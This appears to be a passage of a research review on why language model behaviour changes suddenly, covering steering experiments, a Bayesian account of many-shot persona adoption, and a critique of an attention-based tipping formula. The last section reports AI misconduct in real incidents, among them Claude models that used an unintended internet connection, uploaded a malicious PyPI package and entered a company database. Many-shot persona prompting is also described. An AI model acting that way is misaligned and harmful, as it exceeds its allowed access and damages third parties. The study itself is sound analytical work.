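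The comparison is imperfect because Gemma is a smaller model and may have represented the text less well. Both probes also had an easier task than predicting outcomes in a new solution. Zur and colleagues tested them on tokens held out from training, but neighbouring tokens in a text often have similar outcome distributions.

### Changing the preference

Researchers use *steering* to test whether a preference that probes can detect also influences the answer. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations during generation. Zur and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 runs that led to a certain answer, subtracted the average from 500 runs that didn't, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote.

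In the main example, Llama was asked for the percentage profit or loss on a book. The right answer was a 3% profit, but Llama originally answered a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly well until the 114th token, "loss", where the outcome distribution also changed sharply. After that, steering almost never worked. We would expect this if the model can be redirected only while several answers are still open, but the steering experiments covered just four questions.

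Other attempts had less success. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, the strongest edit moved the log-odds in the intended direction in 68% of cases but never changed the model's written answer. It shifted the log-odds by only 0.115 on average, while their typical distance from an even choice was about 2.58. A shift that small would rarely change the answer even if the log-odds controlled it completely, so the experiment doesn't settle whether they do.

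In the maze, steering towards a chosen move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, as often as a random push of the same strength. The researchers had chosen activations that showed how decided the model was, and these may not be the ones that determine which direction it chooses. Even replacing all the activations at one layer over the last 12 tokens with those from a different decision produced that decision's move in only 21% of cases.

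Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the second most probable move was correct, the forced choice switched to that move in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7. When the probability was 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. But these were forced choices too, and with more reasoning the model might have noticed that the added sentence was wrong.

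Dalton's experiments show that written reasoning can also override an answer that the model already has. On ten addition problems, one version of Olmo-3 wrote a complete but wrong calculation, although it could give the right sum when asked directly. When given its own wrong calculation, it repeated the wrong sum all ten times. The fully trained version could also answer all ten directly, but it copied the mistake in seven and corrected it in three.

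Early preferences may affect the outcome even when steering fails, because researchers may have changed the wrong activations. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that the features which predict a model's later behaviour differ from those that steering methods usually target. Some early signals do influence the outcome. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes of the activations could often predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a music player, before any reasoning appeared. Steering those activations reversed some of the decisions. In most cases the reasoning also became longer, as the model either justified the new decision or argued against it.

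## How does accumulating evidence produce a sudden change in behaviour?

A language model's behaviour can also change suddenly as its prompt gets longer. Suppose a prompt lists personality questions, each followed by the answer a psychopath would give, and ends with a new question. After a few examples, the model usually still gives its normal answer. After several dozen, it may give the psychopath's answer almost every time. One explanation is that the model acts as if it were weighing two hypotheses about the kind of text it is continuing, and each example adds some evidence for the initially less likely one.

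### Steady evidence, sudden change

By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a ratio: how probable the evidence is under that hypothesis, divided by how probable it is under the alternative. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If each of $N$ examples contributes the same amount of evidence $s$, the probability $p$ of the hypothesis follows from

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln(\text{prior odds})+sN.$$

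The log-odds on the left rise in a straight line, but $p$ itself follows an S-shaped curve called a *sigmoid*.

Suppose the prior odds of a psychopathic persona are 1 to 1,000, and each example is about 1.65 times as probable under the persona as under normal behaviour. Each example then contributes 0.5 nats of evidence, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
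|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 5 | −4.4 | 1.2% |
| 10 | −1.9 | 13% |
| 14 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 20 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 25 | 5.6 | 99.6% |

The persona's probability reaches 50% after about 14 examples, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about nine. The first five examples raise it from 0.1% to 1.2%, a twelvefold increase that someone reading the model's answers would hardly notice. Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds, so no single example is decisive.

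A rarer persona would appear later but just as quickly. With prior odds of 1 to a million, the switch would come after about 28 examples, and the persona's probability would still take nine examples to rise from 10% to 90%. In contrast, when the output forks at a single word, one token carries several nats of evidence and can reverse the odds by itself.

The earlier limit on large jumps doesn't apply here, because the user supplies examples that the model would rarely have written.

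### Five personas

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this account on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a statement was one the model would make. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of them and "no" to the rest, so a model that had only learned to say "yes" would match the persona half the time. The researchers put up to 128 answered questions in the prompt and measured the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next one.

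Earlier studies had found that additional examples help less and less, so their equation discounts later evidence:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log prior odds, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly additional examples lose their effect. The term $am$ is the effect of steering the model's activations with strength $m$.

The discount makes the change more gradual. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 in the example above, with $\gamma$ chosen so that the switch still came at 14 examples, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 18 examples instead of nine.

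To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues divided the steering strengths into ten groups. They fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ using nine groups, predicted the model's behaviour at the strengths in the tenth, and repeated this for each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation between the predicted and measured switch points, where the persona becomes more likely than normal behaviour, was 0.97. These correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

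The equation also worked for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although this model adopted the personas after only a few examples. For traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87.

These tests show that the equation can predict behaviour at new steering strengths, though most of these presumably lie between strengths used to fit it. They don't show that values fitted to one persona would predict behaviour for another. Bigelow and colleagues also chose personas that models rarely show at first but adopt almost completely within 128 examples, which makes the whole S-shaped curve visible.

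The equation fits averages over many questions better than it fits the raw data. As with the pictures described earlier, the smooth average could hide abrupt switches on individual questions.

### Moving the switch point

For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues subtracted the model's average activations for non-matching answers from those for matching ones. Adding a multiple $m$ of this difference should change the log-odds by $am$, however many examples the prompt contains. They interpret this as a change in the prior, which moves the switch point to

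$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the first example, where evidence isn't discounted, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would move the switch from 14 examples to about 10, and subtracting 2 would move it to about 18. The measured curves shifted in the same way.

The same increase in log-odds can have very different effects on behaviour. Adding 2 to the log-odds would raise the persona's probability from 0.1% to only 0.7% with no examples, but from 13% to 52% with ten. A small change to the prompt or the activations can therefore cause a large change in the model's behaviour when the odds are already close to even.

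The equation holds only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, this range was from −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two personas. With much stronger steering, the answers approached a random choice between "yes" and "no", even when the prompt was very long. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Calling this a change of prior is partly a convention. Because the equation adds its terms, a new prior has the same effect as a fixed amount of extra evidence. The important finding is that the shift doesn't seem to depend on the number of examples.

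The effect of steering can depend on which answer the model already prefers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a steering vector from the difference between Gemma-3-4B's activations for correct and wrong answers, then used it on questions about social bias and safety. The vector shifted the model towards the correct answer on questions where the model already preferred it, and towards the wrong answer where the model preferred the wrong one. A constant shift towards correct answers would have had the same direction in both cases.

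Yu and colleagues also found that the vector pointed in nearly the opposite direction when they built it from questions where the model preferred the wrong answer. This may help explain why persona steering can promote answers that are unlikely at first. But such a vector should work against the persona once the examples have made the persona the more likely option, whereas Bigelow and colleagues found that steering towards the persona raised its average probability at various prompt lengths. A constant shift therefore describes the personas better, at least on average, but it doesn't hold for all steering.

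### Are language models really Bayesian?

The S-shaped curve requires only that the log-odds rise smoothly, even if they rise by the wrong amount. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the strength of the evidence to the model's behaviour instead of calculating it from the examples. Bayes' rule also gives no reason to discount later examples if the examples are independent under each hypothesis.

Researchers can run a stricter test in games where they can calculate how much each observation should change a model's beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a test that correlates the change in a model's log-odds with the change Bayes' rule requires. It can use either the beliefs the model states or those researchers read from its activations.

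The best-known objection concerns models that extend a series of examples themselves. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models the results of 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. If a Bayesian learner gives heads a 70% probability on the next toss, it must, on average, give heads the same probability on the hundredth, because the tosses it generates contain no new information about the coin.

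Falck and colleagues call this the *martingale property*. It is stricter than the martingale described earlier because it compares predictions for different tosses instead of following the probability of one fixed outcome.

Most of the models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, passed when they generated 25 more tosses, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common with 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, all the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. Falck and colleagues concluded that *in-context learning*, or learning from examples in a prompt, is not Bayesian.

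A Bayesian learner also ignores the order of examples when the order carries no information, whereas a language model's predictions often change with it. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that the errors can be small. They measured how many more bits are needed to encode a sequence using a model's predictions than using the ideal Bayesian ones. After 256 examples, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 extra bits per symbol for sequences of two symbols and 0.039 for sequences of four.

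With so many examples, copying the observed frequencies would work almost as well, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the model with that rule. The model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there were few examples. But the rule is a weak comparison in that case, because it gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

Newer models can apply Bayes' rule accurately if they can write out their reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a set of invented protein classes, the probability of each experimental result for each class, and a series of results. Without written reasoning, the models updated their probabilities inaccurately. When they also chose the experiments, the probability they gave the true class ended up at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal experimenter. With written reasoning,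 Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal experimenter.

Filbry and colleagues also made a harder version, in which the probabilities have no exact formula. Gemini-2.5-Pro couldn't solve it by reasoning alone, and sometimes reported the results of simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

These successes show that a model can calculate with Bayes' rule, but its ordinary predictions may not follow it. The persona experiments measured immediate answers, without reasoning, and Filbry and colleagues found large errors in answers of this kind. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) concludes that whether a language model makes Bayesian predictions depends on how it was trained. The log-odds equation is therefore best read as describing how behaviour changes on average, which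 can be useful even if the network doesn't carry out Bayesian inference.

### When early examples reveal nothing

In the persona example, evidence builds up from the start. In some other problems, even an ideal observer learns almost nothing useful until the number of examples nears a threshold, then quickly learns almost everything. Statisticians call this the *all-or-nothing phenomenon*.

Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, proved it for a problem with $p$ variables, of which an unknown set of $k$ are active. Each example gives a random value for every variable, together with the sum of the active ones plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to find out which variables are active. The threshold number of examples is

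$$n^*=\frac{2k\ln(p/k)}{\ln(1+k/\sigma^2)}.$$

With 10,000 variables, 50 of them active, and a noise variance of 1, the threshold is about 135 examples. In a very large problem, an observer with 1% fewer examples than the threshold couldn't identify any appreciable share of the active variables, or even tell better than by guessing whether the sums were related to the variables at all. With 1% more than the threshold, the observer could identify nearly all the active variables. The proof for the case below the threshold requires $k$ to be well below $\sqrt p$, and both results require the signal to be strong enough relative to the noise.

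The threshold is roughly the information needed divided by the maximum one example can supply. An example supplies this maximum only if its sum is as hard to predict as it would be for someone who knew nothing about the active variables. If $n^*$ examples are just enough to identify these variables, every example must have supplied the maximum. An observer therefore couldn't predict the sums any better near the threshold than at the start. *It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) extends this reasoning to other sparse problems, where a version of the "all" half is enough to prove the "nothing" half.

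This also explains why evidence for the existence of a pattern stays hidden. If $I_n$ is the information that $n$ examples give about which variables are active, the average evidence that there is any pattern at all is

$$\frac n2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{k}{\sigma^2}\right)-I_n.$$

Below the threshold, the two terms almost cancel. Above it, $I_n$ can't grow further, so each additional example contributes the full amount, here 1.97 nats. The log-odds are therefore flat at first and then rise steeply, whereas in the persona example they rise from the start. The random codewords in masked text diffusion behave similarly.

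Li and colleagues used their general theorem to show that this threshold creates a critical window for in-context learning. In their set-up, every text contains examples, which follow a hidden pattern in half of the texts and no pattern in the other half. Each text ends by naming the pattern or stating that there is none. Suppose we take a text with a pattern, remove the ending and some of the examples, and have an ideal model write the ending. The model will almost always name a pattern if clearly more than $n^*$ examples remain, but only about half the time if clearly fewer remain.

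This result is about an ideal model, which a real language model may not match. There are about $10^{135}$ ways to choose 50 variables out of 10,000, and the method that Reeves and colleagues analyse looks for the best one. Their theorem shows that the examples contain enough information, but it doesn't show that a practical algorithm could extract it.

### Does a steep sigmoid count as a phase transition?

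Bigelow and colleagues describe distinct "phases", in which either normal behaviour or the persona dominates, and a "phase boundary" between them. Strictly, a phase transition is a change that becomes perfectly sharp as a system grows without limit. The all-or-nothing phenomenon meets this definition, because in a large enough problem even a 1% change in the number of examples is enough to cross the transition.

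At any finite size, though, that change is blurred too. Choosing 50 variables out of 10,000 takes about 312 nats of information. At 1.97 nats per example, reliably identifying all 50 would take at least 159 examples. The formula for $n^*$ gives 135 because it uses an approximation that becomes exact only for much larger problems.

The persona equation has no comparable limit. If each example adds the same amount of evidence, the rise from 10% to 90% does narrow relative to the number of examples needed to reach even odds as the persona gets rarer. Its width falls from 64% of that number at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 to 32% at 1 to a million. This resembles the slow narrowing of the window for Gaussian clusters. But a persona's prior odds in a particular model are fixed, so the curve always has a definite width. Even where the curve is steepest, one more example worth 0.5 nats changes the probability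 by only about 12 percentage points.

"Phase boundary" is a reasonable name for the line where the two behaviours are equally likely, but the log-odds pass through zero there at the same rate as they change on either side. The term would be misleading if it suggested that the model had reorganised itself at that point, because the equation describes the same gradual process before and after the switch.

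## Can a formula forecast when a model turns from good to bad output?

A language model can write several correct sentences about the shape of the Earth and then state that it is flat. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, argue that the way a model combines earlier text can cause such a switch, even if the prompt is harmless and the model always picks its most probable next token. They derived a formula for how much good output comes before the switch. The derivation is sound for a very simple model, but tests so far give little reason to think the formula can forecast switches in real models.

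### Attention as a weighted average

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An *attention head* is a part of the network that combines these vectors. It takes the *dot product* of the latest token's vector with itself and with each earlier token's vector, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The dot product is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head exponentiates each dot product and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1. It then outputs the weighted average of the vectors.

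A real model has many heads in many layers, and learned matrices transform the vectors before each head compares and averages them. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, reduced all this to a single head without learned matrices. In their later work, one vector usually stands for a whole phrase or sentence. The formula needs three vectors:

- $C$ is the conversation so far.
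- $B$ is desirable content, such as "The Earth is round".
- $D$ is undesirable content, such as "The Earth is flat".

Suppose the model has already written $B$ a total of $n$ times. The latest item is then $B$, so the weight on $C$ is proportional to $e^{B\cdot C}$ and the weight on each copy of $B$ to $e^{B\cdot B}$. The head's output is

$$v_n=\frac{e^{B\cdot C}\,C+n\,e^{B\cdot B}\,B}{e^{B\cdot C}+n\,e^{B\cdot B}}.$$

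The model next writes whichever of $B$ and $D$ has the larger dot product with $v_n$. The two are level when

$$e^{B\cdot C}\,C\cdot(D-B)+n\,e^{B\cdot B}\,B\cdot(D-B)=0,$$

and solving this for $n$ gives

$$n^*=\frac{C\cdot(D-B)}{B\cdot(B-D)}\;e^{B\cdot(C-B)}.$$

The model writes $B$ $n^*$ times, rounded up to a whole number, before it first writes $D$. Johnson and Huo (2025) note in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* that the prompt and the model's training determine every vector in the formula, so $n^*$ is fixed before the first word of the response.

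### Immediate, delayed or never

The formula allows three outcomes:

- If $C\cdot D>C\cdot B$, the model writes $D$ at once, so $n^*=0$.
- If $C\cdot D<C\cdot B$ but $B\cdot D>B\cdot B$, the model writes $B$ at first and switches to $D$ later.
- If $C\cdot D<C\cdot B$ and $B\cdot D<B\cdot B$, the model keeps writing $B$ and never switches.

In the delayed case, good content brings the switch closer because each new $B$ reduces the conversation's share of attention, and $B$ on its own favours $D$. $B$ can favour $D$ only if $D$ is the longer vector, because if all vectors had the same length, none could have a larger dot product with $B$ than $B$ itself.

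Take $C=(1,2)$, $B=(1,0)$ and $D=(1.5,-1)$. Then $C\cdot(D-B)=-1.5$, $B\cdot(B-D)=-0.5$ and $B\cdot(C-B)=0$, so $n^*=3\times e^0=3$. Because $B\cdot C$ and $B\cdot B$ both equal 1, the head weights every item equally and outputs a plain average.

| Copies of $B$ so far | Average $v_n$ | $v_n\cdot B$ | $v_n\cdot D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.50 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (1, 0.67) | 1 | 0.83 |
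| 3 | (1, 0.50) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | (1, 0.40) | 1 | 1.10 |

After three copies the scores are equal, which Johnson and Huo count as a switch in their tests. Once the model writes $D$, that becomes the latest item, and its dot product with itself is 3.25. Most of the attention then goes to $D$, and the model keeps writing it.

The example also depends on allowing only $B$ and $D$ as outputs. If the model could repeat the prompt, $C$ would score 5 at the start, well above $B$ and $D$. With a full vocabulary, the formula applies only while $B$ and $D$ are the two leading candidates.

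### Longer prompts and more layers

For a prompt with several items $P_i$, each item adds its own term:

$$n^*=\frac{\sum_i P_i\cdot(B-D)\,e^{P_i\cdot B}}{B\cdot(D-B)\,e^{B\cdot B}}.$$

Anyone who can add text to the prompt can therefore change when the switch happens. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, illustrate this with $B=(0.8,0)$, $D=(0.9,0.5)$ and a prompt that contains a neutral item, $(0.4,-0.3)$, twice. If the user also inserts two copies of $(0.2,0.2)$, which points towards $D$, the switch comes after one $B$. Inserting two copies of $(-0.2,-0.2)$ instead delays it until after four $B$s. Polite words should make almost no difference, according to the first of the 2025 papers, because their vectors are probably nearly perpendicular to both $B$ and $D$.

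*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo et al., 2026) uses the same vectors to simulate a model drafting a legal brief. The simulated model repeats the facts, writes six correct passages and then invents a court case. This illustrates the formula but doesn't test it, because the researchers assigned the vectors themselves. They describe the single head as an "intentional simplification".

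Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the calculation to many layers. Each layer mixes the vectors again, so they track the share of the prompt that remains in the latest item. The switch comes when this share falls to

$$\frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(C-B)\cdot(B-D)},$$

which is one quarter in the example above, where $C$ is then one of four items. In their simplified model, extra layers bring back more of the prompt and delay the switch. If attention concentrates on a few items in the deeper layers, the delay soon levels off. If it stays evenly spread, the delay keeps growing with the number of layers.

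### Three questions put to seven models

Johnson and Huo (2026) report the main test in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. They asked seven models from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?". The largest model, Pythia-12B, has 12 billion parameters, and the other six have between 124 and 410 million. For each question, they wrote six desirable and six undesirable phrases, ran them through the model, and averaged each set's vectors from the second-to-last layer to get $B$ and $D$.

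In 19 of the 21 combinations of model and question, the formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed. Random guessing between the two would do this well only about once in 9,000 attempts.

This result is much weaker than it looks because of how the researchers measured the switch. To make a prediction, they let the model write one token and took the vector for the lengthened text. If its dot product with $D$ was at least as large as its dot product with $B$, they predicted an immediate switch; otherwise, they used the formula. To find the actual switch, they let the model continue for up to 300 tokens and looked for the first point where the same condition held. For an immediate switch, the prediction and the observation are therefore the same comparison after the same token, so they can't disagree.

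The six smaller models switched from good to bad output immediately in 13 of their 18 cases, so always predicting an immediate switch would have been right 13 times. The formula was right 16 times. It could not get the 13 immediate cases wrong, so only the other five tested it, and it got three of those right.

Even without this overlap, the evidence would be modest. A method with 72% accuracy, the same as always predicting "immediate", would get at least 16 of 18 independent cases right about 9% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, because they share three questions and some of the models are different sizes of the same design. Huo and Johnson acknowledge both the class imbalance and the dependence between cases.

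Scoring predictions as "immediate or delayed" also barely tests the exponential factor, which sets the length of a delay. If an estimate of $B\cdot(C-B)$ is too high by 5, $n^*$ will be 148 times too large, but the predicted class will usually still be right.

### Hand-picked phrases and the word "not"

Different phrases could change some of the predictions. When Johnson and Huo repeatedly resampled the six phrases on each side, the range of results for many combinations included zero, so they couldn't establish from this sample whether the conversation was closer to $B$ or $D$. They reply that the direction was the same in all six smaller models for the questions about the Earth and vaccines. But the models all received the same phrases, so a bias in the phrases could also produce this agreement.

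Negation causes a more basic problem. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" share most of their words, so their average vectors are close together even though their meanings are opposite. Johnson and Huo found this when they checked the output by meaning. They split the six smaller models' texts, including answers to a control question about the capital of France, into sentences and had Anthropic's Claude classify all 704. A manual check confirmed every label.

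Excluding the control question, the vectors and the sentence labels agreed in 16 of 18 texts on whether undesirable content appeared. In the other two, both of which involved negation, the vectors indicated undesirable content but every sentence was labeled acceptable. These seem to have been the only two texts without an undesirable sentence. If so, always predicting undesirable content would also have matched the labels in 16 of 18 texts. The "undesirable" label also covered off-topic and degenerate sentences, which small models often produce over the course of 300 tokens.

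### Inside a larger network

The formula leaves out most of a transformer, the type of network behind these models. To see how much this matters, Johnson and Huo built one complete transformer layer with ten attention heads, normalization and a feed-forward network, which processes each vector separately. They ran it with 50 sets of random weights. The output always switched to $D$ within 12 steps, and in 40 of the 50 runs it switched at step 5, compared with step 4 for a single attention head on its own.

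The agreement is partly due to the test's design, because the random attention weights were small deviations from the simple head that the formula describes, and the researchers supplied the same vectors for $B$ and $D$. The test shows that the mechanism can still work with the extra components, but not that training produces weights of this kind. The extra components can also have sizeable effects that happen to cancel. Adding only the skip connection, which carries a layer's input forward unchanged, moved the switch to step 2, and adding normalization largely reversed this.

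In trained networks, Johnson and Huo tracked $C\cdot(D-B)$ from layer to layer, since its sign determines whether the switch is immediate. For the question about the flat Earth, it was close to zero when the text entered Pythia-12B and slightly negative in the first few layers. It then became positive, and by the end it was 405 times its early size. For the question about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold. They conclude that the layers create the preference for undesirable content and that this preference isn't already present in the vectors for the input words.

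This contrast suggests that the network processes the two questions differently, but such ratios are hard to interpret when the starting value is close to zero. They also don't test when a switch happens. *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports growth of up to 617-fold in its abstract, which also compares the theory to a paper plane that cannot capture "all the details of modern aviation".

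### Two hundred thousand chatbot replies

Johnson and Huo tested the theory on chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had collected the logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* and used a language model to label all 391,562 messages with 28 codes, such as delusional claims or encouragement of violence. In a sample of 560 judgements, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

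Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to find what predicted an undesirable one. They report odds ratios, where 2 means the odds double and 1 means no effect.

| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48–6.42 |
| User's previous message was undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75–4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92–1.17 |

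They argue that only a theory like theirs predicts this order. If long conversations weakened a model's safeguards, length should matter. If the model mainly reacted to the latest message, that message should matter most. If conversations simply stayed on one topic, they say, the first two odds ratios should be about equal.

The last argument doesn't hold, because an account based only on topic predicts the same order. If some conversations are about delusional topics from beginning to end, the share of undesirable messages over the whole history would identify them better than any single message could, especially when the labels contain errors. The Bayesian account of the persona experiments also predicts this order, because in that account every undesirable message adds evidence about the kind of text the model is continuing.

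The sizes of the odds ratios aren't directly comparable either. If 4.73 compares a history with no undesirable content to one made up entirely of it, raising the undesirable share by ten percentage points multiplies the odds by only 1.17. The labelling may also have strengthened the link between neighbouring messages, because the labelling model's input for each message included the three before it.

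Length had no effect, so the results don't support the delayed case, in which a longer run of good content should itself cause the switch. The delayed case could still be true, because the opening prompt may already have had little influence in most of these conversations.

Johnson and Huo call the result a prediction made in advance, because they published the formula eleven months before the chat logs appeared. The main text of that first paper covers a single response and doesn't state how the share of undesirable messages should compare with the latest message or with length.

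### Evidence from commercial chatbots

Johnson and Huo also cite two reports by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In one, 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts were harmful, with rates from 44% for self-harm to 66% for eating disorders. In the other, researchers posed as users planning violent attacks and gradually escalated their requests to ten chatbots. The rate of harmful responses ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity.

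These findings show that chatbots with safety training can still produce harmful content, but they don't test the formula. The vectors inside commercial models aren't public, so nobody outside the companies can calculate $n^*$ for them. Johnson and Huo instead match general features of the results to parts of the formula, such as attributing differences between topics to different values of $C\cdot(D-B)$. But almost any theory could account for differences between topics, or for replies that get worse as a user escalates.

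Johnson and Huo used Pythia-12B as a stand-in for ChatGPT on eight prompts from the ChatGPT study and found the expected sign every time. This shows how Pythia's vectors are arranged, but ChatGPT's may be arranged quite differently. Safety training can change the arrangement and, as acknowledged in the February 2026 paper, could in principle separate $B$ and $D$ enough to prevent a switch for particular content. Johnson and Huo argue that new topics or hostile prompts could still bring the switch back, because all these models compare vectors in the same basic way.

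### An independent test of the physics

The tests of $n^*$ described so far all come from Johnson and Huo. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) independently tested the physical picture behind the formula, which treats tokens as interacting magnets. They ran GPT-2 on 20 short prompts, each with a right and a wrong next word. For each of the model's 144 attention heads, they calculated from the vectors how strongly the head should favour the right word, and compared this with the whole model's preference.

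The most predictive head had a correlation of −0.70, so it tended to favour the right word less when the model favoured it more. Bhattacharjee and Lee interpret this as a head that works against the rest of the network, and call the result strong evidence for the theory. But they picked the best of 144 heads using only 20 prompts. Even if no head were related to the output, the best one would show a correlation this strong roughly one time in ten.

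Their intervention gave no further support. On a prompt about what cows eat, the model's score for the right word was 0.85 below its score for the wrong one. Switching off the chosen head widened this gap only to 0.88, while switching off a head with little predictive value widened it to 1.72. Bhattacharjee and Lee conclude that the output depends on many heads whose roles vary with the context, which makes it harder to justify a forecast based on one effective head.

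### Fixed geometry or a range of possible texts

Johnson and Huo's formula describes a switch from good to bad text partway through an output, whereas most of the earlier accounts define a switch differently. This change can happen even with greedy decoding, where there is no critical window to find because only one output is possible from the start, as with a deterministic image sampler.

Johnson and Huo are right that random sampling can't cause such changes under greedy decoding. That alone doesn't establish their geometric explanation, because any deterministic rule for continuing a text could produce a change partway through.

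They expect random sampling only to blur the switch, but the blur can be large. Suppose the model in the worked example chose between $B$ and $D$ at random, with log-odds equal to the difference between their dot products (a sampling temperature of 1). The probability of $D$ would be 18% at the start, 50% after three copies of $B$, and never more than 62% however many copies followed. Greedy decoding turns this gradual change into a sudden switch. At a temperature of 1, only 28% of runs would contain three copies of $B$ before the first $D$, compared with 84% at a temperature of 0.1.

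The two kinds of theory make opposite predictions about how correct sentences affect later errors. In the Bayesian account, each correct sentence is further evidence that the text is reliable, so an error should become less likely, whereas in the delayed case of the formula, each one makes an error more likely. Researchers could test this by finding a model and a question for which $B\cdot D$ exceeds $B\cdot B$, starting the reply with different numbers of correct sentences, and measuring how often the next sentence is wrong.

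## What do these switches explain about unexpected behaviour?

AI systems have sometimes abruptly started doing things that nobody asked for. The theory of critical windows helps explain why such a change can be sudden and why it can last. It doesn't explain why the system was capable of the behaviour. Resampling experiments also show that some misbehaviour develops gradually.

### Holiday photos, a threat and a real attack

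In 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the cursor. While staff were recording a coding demonstration, Claude stopped coding and began looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park. During another recording, it accidentally stopped the screen capture and lost all the footage. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes both as amusing errors and doesn't suggest a cause.

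In a more disturbing case the same year, a Michigan student was asking Google's chatbot Gemini for homework help on the problems of ageing adults when it called him a burden on society and told him to die. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes Google's explanation that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses". Some internet users suspected the student had manipulated the chatbot, but he denied provoking it. Google did not answer specific questions about whether such manipulation was possible.

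In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

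Anthropic identified four such incidents, made up of seven runs that each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. These runs are especially useful here because Anthropic resumed some of them from chosen points to see what else the models might have done.

### A usual mode and an unusual one

Li and colleagues explain the Yellowstone incident by dividing an agent's possible outputs into two modes. In the usual mode, the agent keeps coding. In the unusual mode, it goes looking for photos. Texts from the two modes look alike up to some position $t$, and then separate within the next $k$ tokens. By the end of those tokens, nearly every text from the unusual mode has a beginning that the usual mode could not produce:

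$$P_{\text{unusual}}\big(\text{the first } t+k \text{ tokens could also occur in the usual mode}\big)\le\epsilon.$$

The critical window consists of these $k$ tokens.

Suppose one run in 10,000 belongs to the unusual mode. If we resume generation many times from a point before the split, one continuation in 10,000 will turn to photos. Now suppose the agent types "Yellowstone" into a search engine, which it never does in the usual mode. Every continuation from there belongs to the unusual mode, so the probability of that mode has jumped from 0.01% to 100% within a few tokens. The model keeps behaving unusually because its earlier output is now part of the text it is continuing, even though the network itself hasn't changed.

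In practice, a language model gives almost every token some probability, so the separation is rarely perfect. As with the ferret stories, this matters most when the mode is rare. Even if the search is 1,000 times as likely in the unusual mode as in the usual one, about 91% of continuations would still belong to the usual mode.

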